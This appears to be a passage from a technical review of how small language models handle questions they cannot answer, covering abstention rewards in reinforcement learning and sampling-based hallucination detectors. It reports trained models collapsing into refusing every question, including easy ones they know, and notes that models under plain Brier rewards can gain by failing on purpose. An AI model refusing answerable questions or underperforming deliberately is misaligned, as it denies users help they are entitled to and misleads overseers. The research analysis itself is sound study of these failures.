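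| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B abstained | Granite 2B right | Qwen3 4B abstained | Qwen3 4B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

Granite's abstention rate rises from 7% to 78% as the break-even point passes the model's accuracy of about 47%. Qwen's rate rises most when the break-even point comes close to Qwen's accuracy. Neither model abstains when the break-even point is 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among four options. These results fit the derivation well, but each figure comes from only about 100 test questions, the two models differ in more than size, and the questions are not about rare facts.

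A second check comes from Gao and colleagues, who applied the ternary reward to the same two models as Wei and colleagues but trained them on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B right before | Right after | Abstained after | Llama 3.1 8B right before | Right after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.0% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 38.7% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
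| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 43.2% | 25.2% | 67.8% | 55.8% | 39.0% | 57.0% |
| TriviaQA | 49.7% | 39.2% | 52.2% | 71.6% | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.0% | 83.6% | 8.2% | 81.7% | 71.9% | 18.1% |

Across the eight combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between accuracy before training and abstention after it is −0.88. A well-calibrated model would also abstain more where it knows less, so the correlation doesn't prove excess caution. The share of right answers each model lost after training is better evidence. On all four tests, the less accurate model lost the larger share, and on Natural Questions, Qwen lost 48% and Llama 10%. The two models are nearly the same size, so the table supports an effect of knowledge, which extends to small models only because they usually know less.

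### Collapse into constant abstention

Gao and colleagues found that in some runs their models came to refuse every question. They attribute this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the third kind in the table of advantages above. In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage, however small its reward, as long as it earns more than a wrong answer. A model that knows little produces many of these groups. If 10% of its answers are right, at least 43% of its groups of eight contain no right answer, and the share approaches 90% if it is always right on the same tenth of the questions.

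Abstentions therefore spread early in training, before the model has had much chance to improve its answers. Once all eight answers are "I don't know", their rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. It was worst with the smallest batch size, 64, where the model soon abstained on every question.

The anchor ought to prevent this by pulling the model back towards its original behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, an August paper, explain why it may not. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question at all, *v* the logit of *p*, *v*₀ its value before training and β the strength of the anchor. The training signal on *v* is

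$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\bigr]$$

The first part of the bracket is the expected score of answering, and the last part is the anchor's pull. Both are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model answers less often, the reward for answering a question it knows and the anchor's pull towards its earlier behavior both have less effect. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve seems to show improvement.

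If every question had its own separate *v*, the model would settle close to the ideal threshold. Che and colleagues prove that collapse in their model requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- Abstaining is a choice the model makes during training.
- Questions share part of the machinery that decides whether to answer, so that pressure from hard questions also reaches easy ones.

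Nearly every model meets the first condition on hard enough questions, as the scores on AA-Omniscience showed.

#### A 1.5-billion-parameter model that stops answering

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on TriviaQA and PopQA questions, some that it usually answered correctly and some that it usually got wrong. They restricted its first word to two options, one for answering and one for refusing, so that they could read *p* exactly. They then tracked the model on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind.

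Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout when the researchers forced it to reply. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The model's failures on the hard questions had therefore caused it to stop answering questions it could answer.

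A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, but on average it still answered only 65% of the easy questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hadn't recovered after 8,000 steps. The difference is in the expected direction, but the larger model was trained only once, so the evidence is weak. The researchers also built the question mixtures to make answering unrewarding, and they haven't tested models that phrase refusals freely. The collapse was less extreme on Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzles, where at λ = 10 abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300.

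GRPO can also cancel the penalty a developer chose. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions, each with a reward of 0, and one wrong answer with a reward of −λ. The mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or −2.6, for any value of λ. A lone right answer gets +2.6. A model that rarely answers is therefore trained as if λ were 1. If the developer set λ = 3 to require 75% confidence, training would still push the model to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time.

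Wei and colleagues' models avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest why. With λ = 1, the cancelled penalty makes no difference, and the training questions may have been easy enough that answering scored better than abstaining. Llama's CRAG scores before training support this. They were −4.4 without documents and +5.3 with them, both close to the zero it would have scored by always abstaining.

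### Repairs

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the group of sampled answers. If at least one answer is right, they treat the question as answerable, and an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention earns +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use this reward. The other half reward only right answers, with wrong answers and abstentions both earning 0, so the groups that cause the trap have no effect on that half. The second stage uses the new reward on every question.

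The first stage must leave the model still abstaining on some questions. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout that stage, Llama stopped saying "I don't know" altogether, and the second stage could not restore the reply because there were no abstentions to reward.

| Model, Natural Questions | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
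| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-stage method | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-stage method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The two-stage method raised the number of right answers above the starting level in both models, but it left more wrong answers than the plain ternary reward did. For Qwen, the two-stage method is better than the ternary reward only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.75 times the credit for a right one. For Llama, the limit is about 1.5 times. The paper's reliability score is 0 for a model that refuses every question and equals accuracy for a model that answers every question, so the two-stage method scores higher in both cases.

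Treating a question as answerable after one success in a group also causes a problem for rare facts. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right will succeed at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time. In those groups the reward penalizes abstaining, even though any single answer has a 95% chance of being wrong.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the ternary reward and adjust only the abstention's advantage. They estimate the model's chance of success on the question from the answers it attempted, leaving out abstentions:

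$$\hat p=\frac{\text{right}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}}$$

After GRPO has calculated the advantages, the method adds 1 − 2*p̂* to each abstention's advantage. In the group with one right answer and six wrong ones, *p̂* is 1/7 and the abstention's advantage rises from +0.9 to +1.6. In the group with five right and two wrong, it falls from −0.4 to −0.9. Adjusting the advantages instead of the rewards matters, because a larger reward for abstaining would raise the group's mean and weaken the signal for a rare right answer.

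This method is unlikely to prevent collapse. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, *p̂* is zero and the abstention gets a full extra point. These are the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. Pan and colleagues didn't test for collapse. They trained 8-billion-parameter models for 20 steps and reported one run of each. On AbstentionBench, a collection of mostly unanswerable or ambiguous questions, Llama 3.1 8B did better with this method than with the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would give.

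They also argue that a model doesn't have to be very large to recognise the limits of its knowledge, because their Llama model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on questions with no known answer. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 such questions, and Llama's lead over Claude amounts to one fewer needless refusal. Since nobody could answer these questions, they don't test whether a model can recognise that it lacks a fact that others know.

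Che and colleagues prefer to leave abstention out of training. Their model answers every question and reports a confidence, and an operator applies the threshold afterwards. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, and correctness has enough weight that the model never gains by failing on purpose, as Tan and colleagues found models could under plain Brier rewards. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A small classifier computed the confidence from the model's internal state, and the researchers didn't test confidence written in words. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method with a model trained to state its confidence, and their method scored higher on mathematics whenever errors carried a penalty. It is still unclear which approach works better for factual recall.

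### Small and large models after the same training

Abstention training affects the guess rate most directly, and it can leave a small model with a lower guess rate than a larger one. In Jha and colleagues' study, an abstention reward of 0 lowered Granite 2B's guess rate from 88% to 7%, but Qwen3 4B's only from 79% to 61%. Granite's error share was then 6% and Qwen's 27%, mostly because Granite abstained more often. Granite answered only 15% of the questions correctly, while Qwen answered 56% correctly.

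If two models have the same guess rate, the gap between their error shares equals that rate multiplied by the difference in their accuracy. When a small model's accuracy is 20% and a large one's is 50%, lowering both guess rates from 90% to 30% shrinks the gap from 27 percentage points to 9, but the small model still makes 1.6 times as many errors.

Chen and colleagues' PopQA results don't follow this pattern. The 4-billion-parameter model's error share fell from 82.2% to 46.6%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, so the gap widened from 11 points to 20. If the smaller model still answered 10% to 16% of the questions correctly, guessing accounts for 16 to 19 of those 20 points under the formula that splits a gap into knowledge and guessing. With the larger model's guess rate of 33%, the smaller one would have been wrong on only about 28% to 29% of the questions.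 The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers made the anchor three times as strong for the smaller model, which would keep it closer to its original habit of answering.

The gap between the models did nearly close in long answers. Before training, 81.9% of the 4-billion-parameter model's claims in biographies were false, compared with 76.2% for the larger model. After training, the figures were 46.5% and 45.8%. The larger model lowered its rate by writing fewer claims, 13.6 per biography instead of 30.0, while keeping almost all of its true ones.

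Abstention training does not close the gap in correct answers. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every PopQA question, the smaller model scored 16.4% both before and after training, and the larger one scored about 20% both times.

An abstention can be useful if the question then goes to another model or a search engine. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics problem through a series of models, each trained with a smaller penalty for wrong answers than the last, until one of them answered. The series reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. All the models were the same size, which works when a less cautious model can solve the problem. For an obscure birthday, a less cautious model of the same size would just be more likely to make up a date, so the question would have to go to a larger model or a search engine.

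## Detecting fabrication by sampling several answers

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates. A model that had stored the date would probably have repeated it. Several methods for detecting fabricated answers therefore ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness, and treat disagreement as a warning. These methods need no reference answer and no change to the model.

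For arbitrary facts, the idea follows from training models to predict the next word. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will give the same date five times about once in 18 billion tries, while a model that gives the right date a probability of 95% will give that date all five times in 77% of tries.

### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Temperature, a setting that controls randomness, also affects how much the answers vary. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely next word. At 1, it draws each word with the probability the model assigns it. In between, it picks the most likely word more often than it would at 1.

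SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, compares the answer being checked with several sampled answers. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) list three ways to make the comparison: counting overlapping words, applying an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another), or asking a language model whether the answers agree.

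Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, use the word-counting version. They estimate from the samples how probable each of the answer's *T* words is, then compute

$$\text{score}=1-\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t)\right)$$

For a one-word answer, the score is 0.2 if that word makes up 80% of the sampled words and 0.8 if it makes up 20%. A high score therefore indicates disagreement among the samples, although Datta and colleagues describe it as a sign of consistency.

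Word counts are a crude guide, because two answers can share few words and mean the same. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, compares meanings instead. Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually five or ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
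3. Work out each group's share *q* of the total, either by counting answers or by adding up the probabilities that the model gave them.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares.

$$H=-\sum_{c} q_c\log_2 q_c$$

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born on 3 July 1994" entails "She was born in 1994", but the second does not entail the first, so they belong in different groups.

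Suppose five samples give the answers D, A, B, D and C. The four groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.4 × 1.322 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.922 bits. Five identical answers give 0 bits and five different ones give 2.322 bits. With five samples and simple counting, only seven values are possible, so many questions get the same score.

### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

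A system that detects that a small model is uncertain can pass the question to a larger one. In September 2026, Mudgal's *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested this with models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters. In the case above, which comes from that study, Qwen2.5 0.5B first answered D, the five samples disagreed, and Qwen2.5 3B then gave the right answer, B.

The study used seven pairs of models and five tests with fixed options, covering yes-or-no questions, school science, sentence completion and pronoun resolution. For each pair and test, Mudgal set aside 15 questions and used the average semantic entropy of those the small model got right as the threshold. The larger model answered questions with entropy above the threshold, and the small model's most common answer was kept for those below it.

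Mudgal also measured token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the reply. This entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 combinations of pair and test, for both right and wrong answers. Mudgal concludes that token-level confidence is useless in models this small and that semantic entropy recovers a signal. The table gives the change in accuracy from passing on doubtful questions, averaged over the five tests.

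| Small model | Larger model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +26.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | +20.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +18.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | +8.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | +5.0 points |
| SmolLM2 360M | SmolLM2 1.7B | +3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | −3.0 points |

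The average gain was 22.0 points for pairs from different families and 6.8 points for pairs from the same family. Family probably matters little, since Qwen2.5 0.5B gained slightly more from Qwen2.5 3B, which is in the same family, than from Phi-3.5-mini. The same-family average is low mostly because the larger model in some of those pairs is weaker.

Much of the gain may come from using a better model. On the sentence-completion test, SmolLM2 passed 80% of the questions to Phi-3.5-mini, and accuracy rose from 20% to 65%. If Phi-3.5-mini alone gets about 76% of the test questions right, passing it a random 80% of them would produce the same result. None of the seven methods studied passed questions at random or always used the larger model, so the contribution of semantic entropy is unknown.

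The measurements are also noisy. In six of the seven pairs every score is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a test of 20 questions. Before any questions were passed on, SmolLM2 scored 70% on the pronoun test in one of its two pairs and 40% in the other.

Some scores suggest that the software failed to parse the answers. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0% on the pronoun test, which has two options per question. Random guessing would get all 20 questions wrong only about once in a million attempts. In another example, the samples for a yes-or-no question had an entropy of 1.371 bits. Two options can produce at most 1 bit, so some replies must have been neither yes nor no. A larger model that writes its answers in a form the software can parse would score higher for that reason alone.

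The claim about token entropy conflicts with the samples. Mudgal reports that each token in these short replies had a probability above 0.999. If D had such a probability, five samples would contain three other letters only about once in 100 million tries. Averaging over a long reply can't explain the conflict. A letter with 1.9 bits of entropy would have to be averaged with nearly 4,000 near-certain tokens to bring the mean below 0.0005 bits, and the limit was 128 tokens. The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake in recording the token probabilities.

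#### When sampling costs more than it saves

Mudgal's method used about 640 tokens per question, against 2 to 120 for a single reply from the small model. A more useful comparison is with sending every question to the larger model. Suppose the cost of a reply is proportional to the number of parameters, *s* for the small model and *L* for the large one. With *k* samples and a share *r* of questions passed on, the cost per question is *ks* + *rL*. This is less than *L* only if

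$$r<1-\frac{ks}{L}$$

With five samples from SmolLM2 360M and Phi-3.5-mini as the larger model, sampling saves computation only if SmolLM2 passes on less than 53% of questions. It passed on 80% in the sentence-completion test, and at that rate the arrangement takes 27% more computation than using Phi-3.5-mini for everything. The limit is 17% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B. For Gemma 3 1B and 4B, the five samples alone take more computation than one reply from the larger model. Sampling makes more sense when the larger model runs on someone else's computer and the aim is to send it as few questions as possible.

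A model can also learn to decide, before it answers, whether to solve a problem or delegate it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts at each problem and labelled it "solve" or "delegate", then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the label. They scored the choices with macro-F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores, which balance precision and recall.

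On mathematics, Qwen3 4B reached 0.80 after this training. Without training, agreement between five answers gave 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76. The trained choice took about 151 tokens, far fewer than five full solutions would take. After fine-tuning on the bare labels, the 4B model kept only 13% of its original problem-solving performance, whereas reinforcement learning preserved all of it. These results on mathematics problems, like those on Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzles, may not carry over to obscure names.

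### Results on open factual questions

Villani and colleagues compared detectors on open questions across ten models, using 500 questions per test where available. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and used a GPT model to judge the answers. The table gives AUROCs for the Llama models and GPT-4o-mini. Average token entropy needs only one answer.

| Model | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | SelfCheckGPT, TriviaQA | Token entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, NQ-Open | SelfCheckGPT, NQ-Open | Token entropy, NQ-Open |
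|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.675 | 0.682 | 0.748 | 0.527 | 0.534 | 0.554 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.672 | 0.573 | 0.670 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.544 | 0.563 | 0.574 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.668 | 0.594 | 0.626 | 0.566 | 0.508 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.622 | 0.645 | 0.584 | 0.696 |

On NQ-Open, every detector was close to chance for the Llama models. The TriviaQA results look better but may not measure recall from memory. The researchers used a copy of the dataset in the format of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and hallucination rates were as low as 4%, which suggests the models could read the answer in a passage.

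Token entropy was also the best of the three detectors for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. This is further reason to doubt Mudgal's conclusion that token-level signals vanish in small models.

Two other studies report higher scores on TriviaQA. The rows for Llama 3.2 3B below come from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), and those for Llama 3.1 8B come from *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). Both studies also tested probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input. One kind is trained to predict semantic entropy, and the other, labelled PC, is presumably trained to predict whether the answer is correct.

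| Model and test | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Answer likelihood | Entropy probe | PC probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.664 | 0.723 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BioASQ | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.656 | 0.697 | 0.669 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedicalQA | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.690 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | – | 0.851 | – | 0.744 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | – | 0.706 | – | 0.649 | 0.715 |

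Semantic entropy worked best on the test where the 3B model was most accurate and worst on the test where it was least accurate. On MedicalQA, the likelihood of a single answer worked just as well, so sampling more answers didn't help. Rare facts are probably more like MedicalQA than TriviaQA, because the model knows few of the answers, but three tests that also differ in subject aren't enough to establish a general pattern.

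*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) illustrates how much the set-up matters. It tested compressed versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on 200 TriviaQA questions without source texts. On Llama, a baseline that compares words had the highest AUROC (0.836) and semantic entropy had the lowest (0.691). On Qwen, semantic entropy had the highest (0.892). Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so the intervals around the AUROCs are too wide to rank the methods. Llama's accuracy was 6.0%, less than a tenth of its accuracy in the other study. Compression alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and a strict grading rule that rejected correct answers may have contributed.

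### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Gemma 3 1B had near-zero semantic entropy on all of Mudgal's tests because it repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, so it rarely declined to answer.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all five samples for every question it gets right and for 40% of those it gets wrong. The AUROC is then 0.80, since the detector ranks 60% of right–wrong pairs correctly and ties on the rest. If the model gets 20% of questions right, then out of 100 questions it will give 20 unanimous answers that are right and 32 that are wrong. A user who trusts only unanimous answers would be misled 62% of the time.

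Models are more likely to repeat the same error on some rare facts than on others. If a person's name leads a model to assign one nationality a probability of 90%, five samples will all contain that nationality 59% of the time. Semantic entropy should therefore detect invented birthdays much more easily than wrong nationalities.

A low temperature makes repeated errors more common. Suppose that at temperature 1 a wrong answer has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20%. All five samples then give the wrong answer about 33% of the time. At 0.7, which Mudgal used, the 80% rises to 88%, and all five samples give the wrong answer 52% of the time.

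Cherif (2026) reports an even worse result in *HalluScan*. In four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, wrong answers had slightly lower semantic entropy than right ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Cherif attributes this to small models converging on common misconceptions. The paper reverses the scores before reporting an AUROC of 0.527 over 600 answers, so the original figure was 0.473. With a standard error of about 0.024, that is indistinguishable from chance.

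The breakdown by test also contradicts the explanation. On TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions, the original scores pointed in the right direction, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The clear reversal came from the science questions in ARC-Challenge, where only 5 of 200 answers were wrong. Agreement between samples, measured by the claims they shared, did better overall, with an AUROC of 0.638.

Disagreement can also be a false alarm, as with Wang and colleagues' questions that had several correct answers.

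### Judging whether two answers mean the same

The grouping step has to judge whether answers mean the same thing, and its mistakes affect the score in both directions. Merging different answers makes a fabrication look consistent, while separating equivalent answers makes a fact that the model knows look like a guess.

Researchers usually compare the sampled answers with a separate entailment model from the DeBERTa family. Chakrabarti, for example, used one to sort 25 samples by whether each supported, contradicted or was neutral towards a single claim. Datta and colleagues converted each answer into a vector and grouped answers whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.75. Mudgal used a similar method, based on the words in each answer, with a threshold of 0.85.

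Grouping answers by their words works poorly for facts. If the method simply counts words, "He was born on 3 July 1994" and "He was born on 3 June 1994" count as the same answer, because they share six of seven words and have a similarity of 0.86. "Lazar Ristovski" and "The director was Lazar Ristovski" count as different answers, with a similarity of 0.63. This hardly affected Mudgal's results, because the tests had fixed options, but it would matter on PopQA.

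An operator with one small model might also want it to judge whether its sampled answers mean the same thing. None of these studies tried that, and there are reasons to expect it to work poorly. Deciding whether Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento are the same person takes knowledge that a small model may lack, as Nishida and colleagues' test of alternative names suggests. A model that lacks this knowledge would treat two correct answers as a contradiction. Entailment models are also small and have the same weakness.

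Grouping the answers also adds computation. Comparing every pair among five answers in both directions takes up to 20 entailment checks, and comparing ten answers takes up to 90.

### Cheaper signals from a single answer

Villani and colleagues propose a score that needs only one answer and its token probabilities. They first collect the token entropies from answers known to be right. Let *F*₀(*h*) be the share of those entropies that are at most *h*. The score for a new answer combines its average and maximum token entropy:

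$$\text{score}=\sqrt{F_0(h_{\text{mean}})\,F_0(h_{\text{max}})}$$

If an answer's average entropy exceeds 70% of the reference values and its maximum exceeds 98%, the score is 0.83. Including the maximum helps catch sentences that are predictable except for one invented name.

Across 80 combinations of model and test, the method's median AUROC was 0.653, statistically indistinguishable from that of semantic entropy with ten samples. Plain average token entropy had a median of 0.652, so the refinement added almost nothing. The researchers also warn that the method works less well on answers shorter than ten tokens, which include most names and dates.

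Probes are another way to avoid sampling. Datta and colleagues recorded the final layer's activations when the model produced the first token of its answer, then trained a small neural network to predict whether the answer was right. In their tests, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English and German, but named Albemarle when asked in Hindi. They report that the probes beat both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language they tested.

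In the table of Llama results above, by contrast, semantic entropy beat both probes on TriviaQA by 7 to 16 points. The difference probably comes from the training data. Datta and colleagues trained each probe on about 2,000 questions of one kind, such as capitals, and tested it on 500 more of the same kind. A probe trained this way can learn which sorts of place the model tends to get wrong. Their versions of the sampling methods were also fairly crude.

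A probe that depends on such patterns may fail when the questions change. When the researchers trained probes on the capitals questions in English and tested them in the other four languages, the average AUROC fell from 0.80 to between about 0.5 and 0.65. Training on all five languages together prevented most of this drop. An operator would therefore need labelled examples of each kind of question users ask, which sampling doesn't require.

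### Whether size makes fabrication easier to detect

The performance of sampling methods shows no clear trend with model size. In Villani and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy did about as well on TriviaQA with a 1-billion-parameter Llama as with a 13-billion one. In the other two studies, it scored 0.884 on TriviaQA with a 3B Llama and 0.851 with an 8B one.

Datta and colleagues' probes give a mixed picture. The table shows each model's accuracy in English and the probe's AUROC.

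| Model | Capitals, accuracy | Capitals, AUROC | Countries, accuracy | Countries, AUROC | Science exams, accuracy | Science exams, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 0.82 | 73% | 0.79 | 43% | 0.76 |
| Llama 8B | 74% | 0.79 | 77% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.78 |
| Mistral 24B | 80% | 0.76 | 77% | 0.86 | 70% | 0.82 |
| Llama 70B | 86% | 0.80 | 84% | 0.87 | 74% | 0.84 |

Detection improved with model size on science exams and on questions about which country a place is in, but not on questions about capitals. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, so the improvements are probably real, though two model families are too few to attribute them to size alone.

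Yang and colleagues' trained models seem to show the opposite, since their macro-F1 on mathematics fell from 0.80 for Qwen3 1.7B to 0.75 for Qwen3 14B. But the larger model may judge its abilities just as well, because macro-F1 also depends on how many problems a model can solve. A model that declines to answer 80% of the problems it can't solve and 20% of those it can has a macro-F1 of 0.80 if it can solve half of the problems and 0.74 if it can solve four in five.

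Two earlier studies suggest that larger or more heavily trained models might repeat their errors more. In the clearest cases that Yeom and colleagues examined, the wrong first token had an average probability of 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest. At those probabilities, all five samples would start with the same wrong token 0.3% of the time in the smallest model and 6% in the largest. Yao and colleagues found that distillation made Qwen3 14B's repeated answers agree more often without making them much more accurate.

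The signal can persist even when models know less. On capitals, the four models' accuracy was about 60% lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English, while the probes' AUROC was only 6% to 11% lower. Because chance is 0.5, those AUROC percentages understate the probes' loss. A fall from 0.79 to 0.70 removes almost a third of their advantage over guessing, though that is still much less than the models lost.

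As with the P(True) filter, a detector with the same AUROC is less useful on a model that knows less. In the example where 40% of wrong answers were unanimous, raising the model's accuracy from 20% to 60% would cut the error rate among its unanimous answers from 62% to 21%. With a large model, the problem is false alarms, as in Hron and colleagues' knowledge-graph experiment.
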